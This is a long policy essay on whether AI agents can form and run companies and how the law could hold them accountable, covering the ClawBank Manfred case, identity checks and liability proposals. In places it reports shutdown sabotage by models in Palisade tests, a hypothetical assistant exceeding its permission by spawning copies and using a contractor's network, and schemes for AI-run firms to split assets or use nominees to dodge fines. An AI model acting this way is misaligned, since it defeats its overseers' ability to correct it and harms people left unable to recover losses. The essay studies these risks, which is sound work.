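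Wyoming went further in 2021 with a special kind of LLC for DAOs. Its bill distinguished organisations that their members manage from those that are "algorithmically managed". MetaLeX's commentary *Wyoming’s Legal DAO-saster* calls this distinction absurd and complains that the bill never defines algorithmic management. As first enacted, the law accepted an algorithmically managed organisation only if someone could update its smart contracts. Bayern's technique is nearly the opposite, since the founder gives up the power to intervene.

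The Marshall Islands followed in 2022 with an act that lets DAOs register as LLCs. Like Wyoming, it added rules for DAOs to an existing LLC law instead of creating a new kind of legal person. A DAO from either place usually has many human members who vote with digital tokens, so people rather than an AI make the decisions, and the software carries them out.

Bayern cites Vermont's law as a sign that legislatures are moving towards giving software legal authority. The law supports his argument about operating agreements, since courts can hardly call it absurd for code to govern a company when a statute allows it. But letting code govern a company does not remove the need for members, so such laws do little to support the claim that an LLC can continue without them.

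### Why one permissive state might be enough

Bayern's technique could work even if some states rejected it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company is registered governs its internal organisation, wherever it does business. A Delaware company that trades only in Ohio still follows Delaware's rules on who may own and manage it. If Delaware adopted its 2026 draft form for AI-managed companies, other states would generally have to accept companies formed under it.

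Courts have applied the doctrine broadly. In 1987 the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote its shares in its Panamanian parent because Panama's law allowed it, although Delaware law would have prohibited this if the parent had been a Delaware company. The European Union has a similar principle. In the *Centros* case of 1999, its Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a UK company that did no business in the UK, even though the owners had formed the company there to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule.

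LoPucki thinks AI-controlled companies are almost impossible to prevent because jurisdictions compete for registrations. Governments earn money from registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A founder can choose any jurisdiction, so a government that adds restrictions loses customers to one that does not. An existing company can also move. Of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki studied, all but China and Japan had at least one legal route for companies to enter and leave. A ban would therefore work only if nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

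The doctrine has exceptions. California applies some of its own rules to companies registered elsewhere that operate mainly in California. Several European countries require a company to register where it has its real headquarters. LoPucki argues that such rules would hardly constrain an AI, because they mostly concern relations among shareholders, directors and the company, which matter little when one program controls all three.

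LoPucki's own account suggests a stronger remedy. A US state can set conditions for outside companies doing business there, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce, and it can seize assets within its borders. It could presumably require any company trading there to name a human who is accountable for it. LoPucki is right that governments have rarely used these powers against companies registered elsewhere, but the obstacle is more political than legal.

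His forecast about disclosure was also too pessimistic. In 2018 he thought a federal bill requiring companies to name their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, was unlikely to pass. Such a rule would force a company with no human behind it to admit that or lie. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which covered essentially all companies until the government narrowed it. New York then created its own ownership database for LLCs, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, and new LLCs covered by the law have 30 days to report. Competition for registrations did not prevent either law. But New York was the only state to have passed such a law, and it uses the federal definition of which companies must report, so federal exemptions can shrink its reach too.

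### What a court would have to decide

Software can direct a company in practice if a member or director follows its instructions, and neither Scherer nor LoPucki disputes this. No court is known to have decided whether a company can continue to exist with no human owner, either as an LLC with no members or as one of two companies that own each other. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI or other autonomous system has yet received legal personhood itself.

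Bayern expects the question to reach a judge late. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours learn that a robot controls the owner. They object, but it is hard to identify a legal wrong they have suffered. If the court dissolved the company, it would also have to decide who gets the house. The seller has already been paid, so giving her the house too would be a windfall. Bayern concludes that judges would have little reason to undo what had been done.

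He is probably right about the neighbours, but other people would have better reasons to sue. The founder's heirs might argue that she never validly gave up the company, and her creditors might say that she moved assets into it to avoid paying them. LoPucki notes that a few courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners when it issued no shares. His solution is for the founder to act through another company, which renounces its claims and then dissolves. That might leave nobody to inherit, but a judge could easily find the arrangement suspicious.

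A court defeat in one state would not settle the matter elsewhere, because each state's courts interpret that state's own LLC statute. The next founder could register in a state whose courts had not yet ruled.

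## What AI agents have done at company registries and where a person was needed

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, an American project that sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said in a post on X that Manfred had acted without any direct instruction to form a company, and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. ClawBank also said the agent had obtained a tax number, a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Manfred and Aineko are named after characters in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005).

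Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told the news site CoinDesk that he knew of no earlier case of an AI agent completing the formation of its own company. A post on X in the agent's name said, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." Da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the post but calls the achievement "reported" and "claimed". That caution is sensible because nearly everything known about the case comes from ClawBank.

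### What happened in Ohio

In Ohio, a company is created by the state filing, not by the tax number or the bank account that much of the coverage concentrates on. According to an older form from the Ohio Secretary of State, an LLC's legal existence begins when the office files its articles, or on a later date that the founder chooses within 90 days. The tax number, called an Employer Identification Number (EIN), only identifies the company to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insurance on the bank account protects the depositor if the bank fails and is not evidence of who the depositor is.

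The Ohio filing is therefore the most important step, but it has the least published detail. JBizNews gives the company's name and state. Longer accounts describe how Manfred filled in the tax form, but they don't quote the Ohio articles or identify the person who signed them.

The order of events is also unclear. In BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, the agent gets the tax number and then opens an account in Aineko's name. JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the agent registered a company in Ohio. If so, that account must have belonged to another customer, since Aineko did not exist yet.

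### Who stands behind Aineko

The published accounts disagree about what Conder did. BlockEden.xyz says no human signed the founding documents, and the software company Redwerk makes a similar claim in *Responsibility Gap*. Claw Times, relying on another site's report, says US law lets an AI form a company if a human co-signs the initial filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" but gives no source, and the same article advertises the story as needing no human signature.

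BlockEden.xyz quotes ClawBank as saying that the company operates within existing US frameworks, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required". This wording is compatible with Conder owning Aineko outright but does not confirm it.

BlockEden.xyz's account of the tax form weakens the claim in its own headline. The IRS requires the form to name a responsible party, a natural person with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the company. Either the form named Conder or another human, so Manfred was not the controller on record, or it contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate. The bank would also have needed a human's identity documents.

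Aineko is most likely an ordinary LLC owned by a person or by a human-owned company, and software filled in the forms. Conder already had his own company, Fraction Software LLC. Manfred is not a legal person and so cannot own a share in anything, although Claw Times writes that Aineko "belongs to the agent itself". Aineko could instead have no members at all, as in Bayern's technique, but nobody at ClawBank is reported to have said that.

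Whether Manfred controls Aineko is a separate question from who owns Aineko. If Conder can switch the agent off or withdraw its access to the account, he can refuse what it proposes, so he has kept control under the test used for nominee directors. This holds even though he gave no direct instruction to form a company. Employees also act without instructions, using authority that their employer can take back.

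### A contract for a logo

On 18 June 2026 ClawBank and Shodai, a company that builds software for agreements, announced that two incorporated AI agents had signed a contract with each other. According to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, both agents' companies were registered in Ohio. The contract was for a logo and had a single milestone.

According to the companies, as reported by Unchained, the two agents negotiated the scope, price, deadline and terms of acceptance, then signed through a standard electronic-signature service. The document was a Ricardian contract, which ties legal prose to a version that software can execute. The signed text contained the address of a program on a blockchain that releases the payment when one side submits the finished work and the other accepts it. If the other side rejects the work, the program follows the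 procedure set out in the contract.

Conder said this was "not a scripted demo", but he also said he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose what to trade and on what terms. Both were ClawBank agents, so Conder seems to have set both the buyer and the seller to work. If he also owned both companies, he was in effect on both sides of the logo sale.

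The contract is less legally novel than the announcement suggests. Companies have always signed through someone or something else, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human was aware of it or reviewed its terms. Once each agent had a company to sign for, there was little legal reason to reject the signature. Getting the companies was harder, and involved "a human only at the original filing step", according to the otherwise enthusiastic article about the contract.

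### The steps from filing to trading

Suppose an AI agent sets out to form an Ohio company today to trade cryptocurrency. It must file articles of organisation (Form 610) and appoint a statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, according to ZenBusiness' *How to Get an Ohio LLC*. The company's name must include "LLC" or something similar, and the statutory agent, which can itself be a company, must have an Ohio address and agree to serve. On the older form, the company's purpose and duration are both optional. Someone must sign as an authorised representative, but Ohio does not ask who owns the LLC, either at formation or later in annual reports, which it does not require from LLCs.

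The tax form requires a human. The applicant has to name the responsible party and give that person's taxpayer number, and whoever signs declares under penalty of perjury that the form is correct. The IRS also instructs applicants not to name a nominee. Its online system checks whether the number is valid but cannot check whether the person runs the company. The system issues an EIN within seconds whenever an application goes through, so Manfred's was not unusually fast, although several accounts present its speed as remarkable.

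The bank makes the most thorough check. Banks must verify customers until they reasonably believe they know who the customer is, according to documentation from Synctera, a company that connects software firms to banks. For a business, the bank starts with its legal name, address, tax number and proof that it exists, then asks about the people involved. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) lists photo identification for each person who can sign on the account, and details of everyone who owns 25% or more of the company.

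The federal rule behind this list also requires the company to name one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, even if nobody owns 25%. This requirement matters more for AI, because a company with no human owner would still have to give the bank a human's name. In March 2026 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail identity verification. Rentier Digital presents Manfred's account as disproving this within 53 days. The account would disprove it only if the bank had accepted Manfred as the person whose identity it verified, and nothing published suggests that it did.

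A crypto wallet doesn't require such a check. Moving money between the wallet and the bank usually involves a business that must identify its customers, and here the customer would be the company. Conder said in May that Manfred could already convert money in both directions and might begin trading by the end of the month. ClawBank has since released a trading product, but the reports on it don't include results for Manfred.

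| Step | What the office or business checks | Must someone name a human? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio filing | A complete form and an acceptable name | Not as owner; an authorised representative signs |
| Statutory agent | An Ohio address and the agent's acceptance | No, a company can serve |
| Tax number | The responsible party's taxpayer number | Yes |
| Bank account | The company's papers, and the identity of its signers, main owners and a manager | Yes |
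| Crypto wallet | Nothing, if the user holds the key | No |
| Exchange between dollars and crypto | The identity of the customer, here the company | Usually, through the company's own records |

The registry that creates a legal person requires less than the tax office and the bank, which deal only with legal persons that already exist. An LLC that never got past the first two steps could still own property and sue, but it would have trouble paying anyone in dollars.

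### Services that form companies through an agent

Several start-ups besides ClawBank let a customer form a company by talking to an AI agent. Their documentation is better evidence of where a person is needed than Manfred's posts are, because it describes what paying customers will have to do.

Meow, a financial technology company, began by letting agents open and run business bank accounts, but the customer still needed to have a company first. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes a human forming the LLC through a service such as Stripe Atlas or Clerky, waiting one to two weeks for the tax number and then bringing in the agent. The agent signed up by email and sent the human a link for an identity check. The human completed the check and reviewed the agent's permissions before the agent received access to the account.

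On 28 May 2026, four weeks after the Manfred announcement, Meow added company formation. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder pastes in one prompt and the agent asks for the type of company, the state, the name and the identity of the beneficial owner. For the last of these, the founder uses a phone to give a Social Security number, a driver's licence and a selfie to Plaid, an identity-checking service. Plaid returns a token confirming the result, so the AI model never sees the documents. Meow calls this identity check "the only human-touch step". According to Meow's *Founder Identity Verification*, founders without a US taxpayer number can use a passport and proof of address instead, and the partner bank decides case by case whether that is enough.

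After the account opens, an agent can issue cards with spending limits and send invoices without further help, but Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* says transfers and wires need the user's approval.

Naïve, another start-up, sells an interface through which an AI agent can order a company for $249. The fee covers the state filing, a registered agent and the application for a tax number. Naïve requires an identity check and payment before it passes the order to doola, an established formation company, for filing. In an earlier announcement, Naïve complained that doola and its competitors "all require a human founder in the loop" and promised something different. Naïve's orders now go through doola, so they presumably still require a human founder.

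Clawprint describes the arrangement most openly. It calls the human a "sponsor", who legally owns a Wyoming LLC, while an operating agreement delegates running the business to the agent. The sponsor must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number and must pass an identity check before Clawprint files anything. ClawHub, which distributes Clawprint's software, has flagged it for suspicious patterns, so Clawprint's description is evidence only of how it understands the law, not of how many companies it has formed.

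| Service | What the agent does | Person required | Published cost or time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meow | Collects the details, forms the company and opens the account | Beneficial owner, with identity documents and a selfie | About 15 minutes |
| Naïve | Orders the company, which doola then files | Someone who passes an identity check before filing | $249 |
| Clawprint | Runs the company under its operating agreement | A "sponsor" who legally owns it | About $150; 3 to 10 days |
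| ClawBank | Forms the company and gets its tax number, by its own account | Accounts conflict | Tax number "in seconds" |

The three services with clear documentation all put a human's name on the company. Meow still wants customers to form many companies. On Meow's website, Crawford (2026) argues in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that every agent in commercial use should have a separate company with its own account, now that forming one takes fifteen minutes. One verified person could then be the human named on dozens of companies. The IRS would slow this a little, since it issues only one EIN per responsible party per day.

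### When the bank relies on the register

The bank checks people strictly but relies partly on state records to check the company. To open an account for an LLC, Chase accepts articles that the state has registered, certified or stamped. In most states it also accepts a page from the state's website showing that the company is active. If the state has not verified the founder's filing, the bank is relying on information that nobody checked.

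*How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes an $11 million scheme in which eight people pleaded guilty. The ring altered or invented entries in the state's business register, then opened accounts at about 30 financial institutions by posing as the businesses that were due to receive payments. Each institution had its own identity checks, but the false entries helped the ring pass them.

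The case shows that a bank's check is weaker than it looks when part of the evidence comes from an unverified register. It doesn't show that an AI could have done the same, because the members of the ring were human and investigators caught them. In a *Memorandum of Understanding*, the Ohio Secretary of State and the U.S. Department of Justice agree to work together against fraud in business registration, and they list identity theft and the impersonation of businesses among the harms. Aineko is registered in Ohio, where legislators are considering a bill against AI personhood.

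### Identity checks at Companies House

The United Kingdom has gone further and put the identity check at the register itself. For most of its history Companies House, the UK's company registry, had to accept any filing that was complete and properly delivered. To expose this weakness, Kevin Brewer, who ran a company-formation business, registered John Vincent Cable Services Ltd in 2013 and listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without his knowledge. In 2016 he did it again, listing another minister, a member of parliament and an invented man. Brewer told the politicians what he had done. In 2018 he became the first person in the UK to be convicted of putting false information on the company register, and had to pay about £12,000.

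The anti-corruption group Global Witness searched the register for errors the same year. It found about 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old, including one not yet born, and five people who between them supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. Many of the infants were probably adults who had mistyped their year of birth. But a registry that accepts an unborn owner would also accept an AI with a plausible name and date of birth.

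Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since March 2024, Companies House has been able to query filings, reject information that conflicts with what it already holds, and remove false entries without waiting for a court. A company's registered office must now be an address where documents will reach it. Since 18 November 2025, people with significant control (the UK's term for beneficial owners) and new directors have also had to verify their identities. Existing directors got up to a year to do the same. Companies House expected the requirement to apply to between six and seven million people.

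Most people verify online by matching their face to a passport or driving licence, while others go through an authorised professional such as an accountant. Each person then receives a personal code for every role they take on. Under this system, Brewer could not have registered Cable without Cable's code, and neither his invented man nor an AI could obtain one. Since UK law already requires every company to have at least one human director, a new British company should now have at least one identified human on its record.

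The personal code may be as useful as the check itself. Before the reform, someone who sat on thousands of boards could appear under slightly different names and addresses, and researchers had to guess which entries belonged to the same person. With one code per person, Companies House can count how many boards each person sits on. This makes it easier to spot professional nominees, the people an AI would most likely need.

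### The American ownership law that no longer covers American companies

The United States tried to solve the same problem by creating a separate federal list and leaving state registries unchanged. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. Starting in 2024, it required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. A beneficial owner was any individual who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it.

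In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. BlockEden.xyz overlooks this change in its analysis of Manfred when it asks whom Aineko would name in its report if software controls the company. An Ohio LLC no longer has to file one.

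If the original rule had stayed in force, it would have been a good test of the Manfred story. ClawBank would have had to either name a human with substantial control, which would have contradicted the idea of a "zero-human company", or tell the Treasury that there was none. The application for a tax number is now the only federal form on which a company like Aineko routinely has to name the human in control. The IRS keeps that form confidential as tax information, so suppliers and journalists cannot look it up.

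### What the checks leave to a nominee

Identity checks stop an AI from registering a company in the UK or opening an ordinary bank account in the United States on its own, but not with a willing person's help. Meow's founder needed a few minutes and a phone, and the procedure doesn't test whether the founder or the agent will make the company's decisions. Companies House likewise doesn't test whether a verified director runs the company or just signs whatever they are sent.

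The ownership rules are more relevant, because they cover who is in control and not only who someone is. The IRS's definition excludes nominees, so knowingly naming one on the form means signing a false statement. But these rules are meant to identify a human acting through another human. If an AI directs a British company whose shares belong to a retired teacher, she is correctly listed as the person with significant control because she owns the shares, and the entry is complete without any mention of the AI.

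Someone who controls a company when it is registered can also lose that control gradually. Suppose the teacher reads every proposal in the first month, skims them by the sixth and has stopped opening them after a year. A US company must tell the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes, but no new human has taken over here, so there is no obvious event to report. The bank and the registry would not discover the change by asking for her passport again.

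Even so, requiring a nominee has some value. LoPucki worried about the absence of a human, and a nominee is a human who can refuse to go along or confess to the police. The requirement may also limit how many companies software can form, since a person who is the nominee for a thousand companies attracts attention if someone is keeping count.

Ohio's registry can't count how many LLCs one person has lent their name to. The state doesn't collect owners' names, FinCEN no longer asks American companies for them, and the tax form is confidential. A bank sees only its own customers. If one person lent their name to a hundred agent-run LLCs in Ohio, with accounts spread over a dozen banks, only the IRS could see that they all had the same nominee.

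## Whether a company run by AI can be held responsible

A court can fine a company run by AI or order it to compensate a victim, like any other company. But it cannot imprison the software that made the decisions, and it cannot collect more money than the company has. Many copies of the software can run at once, and the start-up Naïve lets AI agents order new companies for $249 each. Some writers conclude that every company needs a human in control. Others think that a company with the right kind of registration is the best available way to hold AI systems to account.

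### When the AI's operator can pay

In November 2022 a man in British Columbia asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards. That was not the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused his claim. As D'Souza recounts in *Principals* (2026), the airline argued before a tribunal that it could not be responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

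*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling that doesn't bind other courts, but it fits a wider pattern. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes US courts as converging on the view that AI companies bear meaningful responsibility for what their systems do, though the courts rely on four different doctrines and lack a shared explanation. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 federal ruling that let a claim proceed against Workday, a company whose AI screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an employer's agent. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

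Operators could also argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers that agents have exceeded their instructions often enough for deployers to know the risk. In negligence law, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer takes on. In a related case against a developer, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents, accusing it of building and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

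Each of these defendants is a business with money and a reputation. If the airline had instead been an LLC run by an AI, with $200 in its account, the tribunal could still have attributed the chatbot's answer to the company, but the passenger would have had trouble collecting his refund. He would then have needed to find a person behind the company and a legal reason to make that person pay.

### The case against machine corporations

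Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, think companies run by AI would make this problem much worse. They call these companies machine corporations, or M-corps. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they warn that even limited rights for AI could lead to humans losing power.

Part of their worry is that companies have gained many of the rights people have, including the right to spend money to influence elections. Hoel writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". Strictly, the rights would still belong to the company, but this makes little practical difference to someone an M-corp has harmed.

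Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarises the scenario that Hoel and Aguirre fear. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator takes action against one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack in computer security, where one attacker operates many fake identities, except that here the identities would be real companies with the right to sue.

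An M-corp could break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, whereas human managers also have to consider prison. Hoel and Aguirre therefore describe M-corps as "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". LoPucki raised a similar concern in 2018, and it is hard to dismiss, because the threat of prison affects decisions even in companies where nobody is prosecuted.

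The scenario is less convincing about moving assets. Creditors can often recover property that a debtor transferred to avoid paying them, and US courts could apply the rules that allow this to any sister company with assets in the US. They would have much more trouble with one that kept its money abroad, so the threat depends on how many M-corps can trade in a country without keeping assets there that courts could seize.

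Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to prove intent. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and evidence of an M-corp's intent would be spread over reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. The quantity alone seems manageable, since prosecutors could use AI to search the logs, and human managers leave no comparable record of their thinking. A more serious obstacle is that some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read, which researchers call neuralese. If the logs are unreadable or the company has deleted them, prosecutors may have less evidence than in a case against humans, who can at least testify.

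Governments could also shut an M-corp down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control, because states can dissolve the corporations they create. But dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that runs it, which could already be running sister companies. A US state also cannot dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands, though it can stop the company from doing business within the state.

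At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but those laws may not help, because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software. Hoel and Aguirre instead propose requiring any company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to name a person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national registry that would give each AI agent an ID, like a licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. They suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could update those standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

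The banking proposal is probably the easiest to enforce, because US banks already have to identify a human manager before opening a company's account. The human-control rule would be much harder. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. They also leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

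### Which AI did it

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI agents should run companies, because otherwise courts could not tell which AI had done what.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits, because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant that approved the routing. The user barely knew what was happening, and each AI firm can plausibly blame another.

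Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to establish. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a human, such as the user or developer, whom the court can then consider holding liable. *Thick identity* picks out the AI actor itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can impose a penalty that affects its future behaviour.

Thin identity is the more familiar goal, and AB 316 and *Moffatt* both concern who answers for an AI's actions. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, for the same reason that the law punishes employees who commit crimes and not only their employers. If a Wal-Mart worker attacked someone, penalizing Wal-Mart alone would do little good unless the company could have prevented the attack. The worker knew about the attack in advance and could easily have stopped it. An AI agent can be in the same position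 as that worker when its user has taken reasonable care and cannot watch every step.

This argument requires only that an agent pursuing a goal will change its plans when one of them becomes more expensive. The AI system doesn't have to be conscious or fear punishment. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal payoffs. This is some evidence for the claim, although a model's choices in a simulation may not predict what an agent does with real money over several months.

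A penalty also has to reach the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, the authorities blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her. If each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before the court can take them. The law then has to punish both twins to deter either one. How many agents the law should count therefore depends on which of them share goals.

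The threat of dissolution may affect some AI systems less than others. In tests by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions said that "the machine", rather than the model itself, would be shut down. Several models resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. If so, dissolving one company would be a weak threat to an AI whose copies ran other companies.

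### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. An A-corp would be a legal person, like any other company, but AIs would run it and identifiable humans would own it. Founders would have to disclose the owners when forming it, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land in many places.

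The A-corp would act through digital certificates. The human owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. The manager can then issue limited permissions to other AIs. One copy of the assistant might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the public registry, which lists the A-corp's public keys and could also list each agent's permissions. Web browsers already make billions of similar checks every day to confirm that websites are genuine.

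The certificates would make it easier to attribute an action to a company. In an ordinary company, lawyers can dispute whether an employee had authority to sign or acted outside the job. An A-corp could not blame a rogue subagent, because the law would treat any action under its certificate as its own. Investigators could follow the signatures from the action through each delegation to the A-corp and its human owner. They would still have to establish whether the owner did anything wrong.

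Thick identity is supposed to develop without the government having to work out what each AI wants. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and in this scheme they would get both through an A-corp. A manager that gave full permissions to an AI with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's assets, so it would have a reason to vet and monitor its subagents. Careless A-corps would run out of money and disappear. Over time, the survivors should behave like coherent actors that avoid fines because fines reduce what they can do.

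The mechanism is plausible, but the A-corps that fail may harm people before they go broke. It also works only if agents can't get resources elsewhere, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary action would not ensure this. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require AIs that take significant actions to register, and to require businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

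A good reputation could give an agent something else to lose. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a reputation record can discourage misconduct under certain conditions. He says it can also make accepting a temporary pause more attractive than resisting one, though the prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. Reputation deters only if an agent cannot easily start again with a clean record, so it has the same weakness as the A-corp when new companies are cheap to form.

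### Ten companies instead of one

Arbel and colleagues address the risk of AIs forming endless A-corps in a footnote. They argue that each new A-corp would have to pay for registration and capital, and that having too many would make the business harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

AT&T's example is not very reassuring, because its subsidiaries need people to keep accounts and attend meetings, and AI would reduce those costs. An AI could also avoid most fines with a handful of companies rather than millions.

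A company cannot pay more than it has, so if it has capital *K*, faces a fine *F* and gets caught with probability *p*, its expected payment is at most *p* times the smaller of *F* and *K*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI runs a company with $1,000,000 and could make $150,000 by breaking a rule. The fine is $1,000,000, the chance of getting caught is 20%, and nobody can go to prison. The expected payment is then at most 20% of $1,000,000, or $200,000. If the regulator can collect in full, the company would lose money on average by breaking the rule.

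Now suppose the AI splits the business into ten companies with $100,000 each. It has one of them break the rule and moves the profit elsewhere before the regulator arrives. The fine is still $1,000,000, but that company can pay only $100,000, so the expected payment falls to $20,000. The other nine keep their combined $900,000. The nine extra companies would cost $2,241 at Naïve's price, and the split reduces the expected payment by $180,000.

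| Arrangement | Most the regulator can collect | Expected payment | Does breaking the rule pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company with $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Ten companies with $100,000 each, one of which breaks the rule | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| The same ten, but each must have at least $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The same ten with $100,000 each, all liable for each other's fines | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | No |
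| The same ten with $100,000 each, and an owner who can pay the rest | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | No |

Splitting helps here because the AI can confine the misconduct to one company. If all ten broke the rule, each with a 20% chance of facing the full fine, their combined expected payment would again be $200,000.

Requiring companies to hold capital is a clumsy remedy. A requirement that scaled with the size of the business would change nothing, because a company with a tenth of the business would need only a tenth of the capital. A flat minimum would have to exceed $750,000 per company to make this offence unprofitable, so an honest owner with ten small companies would have to tie up more than $7.5 million.

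Making the owner pay the shortfall costs honest businesses much less, but it works only if the owner has money. If she had $100,000 of her own, the regulator could collect $200,000 in total, and the expected payment would be $40,000. If the owner were a paid nominee with no savings, the regulator could collect nothing from her. Making the ten companies liable for each other's fines restores the original deterrent without requiring new capital, provided the regulator knows which companies belong to the group.

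### When every company runs the same model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank similarly concludes that capital requirements for each AI entity would be ineffective. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their activity among many of them with little money in each.

Zucca adds that many AI-run companies will use the same underlying model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. The ten-company example leaves this out. Insurance normally works because only a few customers have accidents in any one year. If 1,000 companies relied on the same faulty model, they might all need to pay in the same week, and their combined capital would run out when victims needed it.

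The model's developer is therefore best placed to prevent such a failure, but under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer, however, passes the risk to victims who never agreed to a price for it. Securitisation rules require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk. In Zucca's model, a developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that companies using its AI could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would need to bear the full harm that its defects cause.

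Capital rules borrowed from insurance could also leave out the worst failures. Some places require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent for a year. Suppose a shared defect has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that year. A company could meet the 99.5% standard without setting aside any capital for that disaster, and spending money on prevention would not reduce the capital it needed. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. He would also combine liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require those developers to hold enough capital to pay.

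Developer liability doesn't depend on finding the humans behind an AI-run company, which makes it especially useful if those humans are nominees. But it covers only harm caused by a defect. If a criminal uses a model with no defect to commit fraud, the developer may have done nothing wrong, and the victims would again have to find the company's owner.

### How far courts would look past the company

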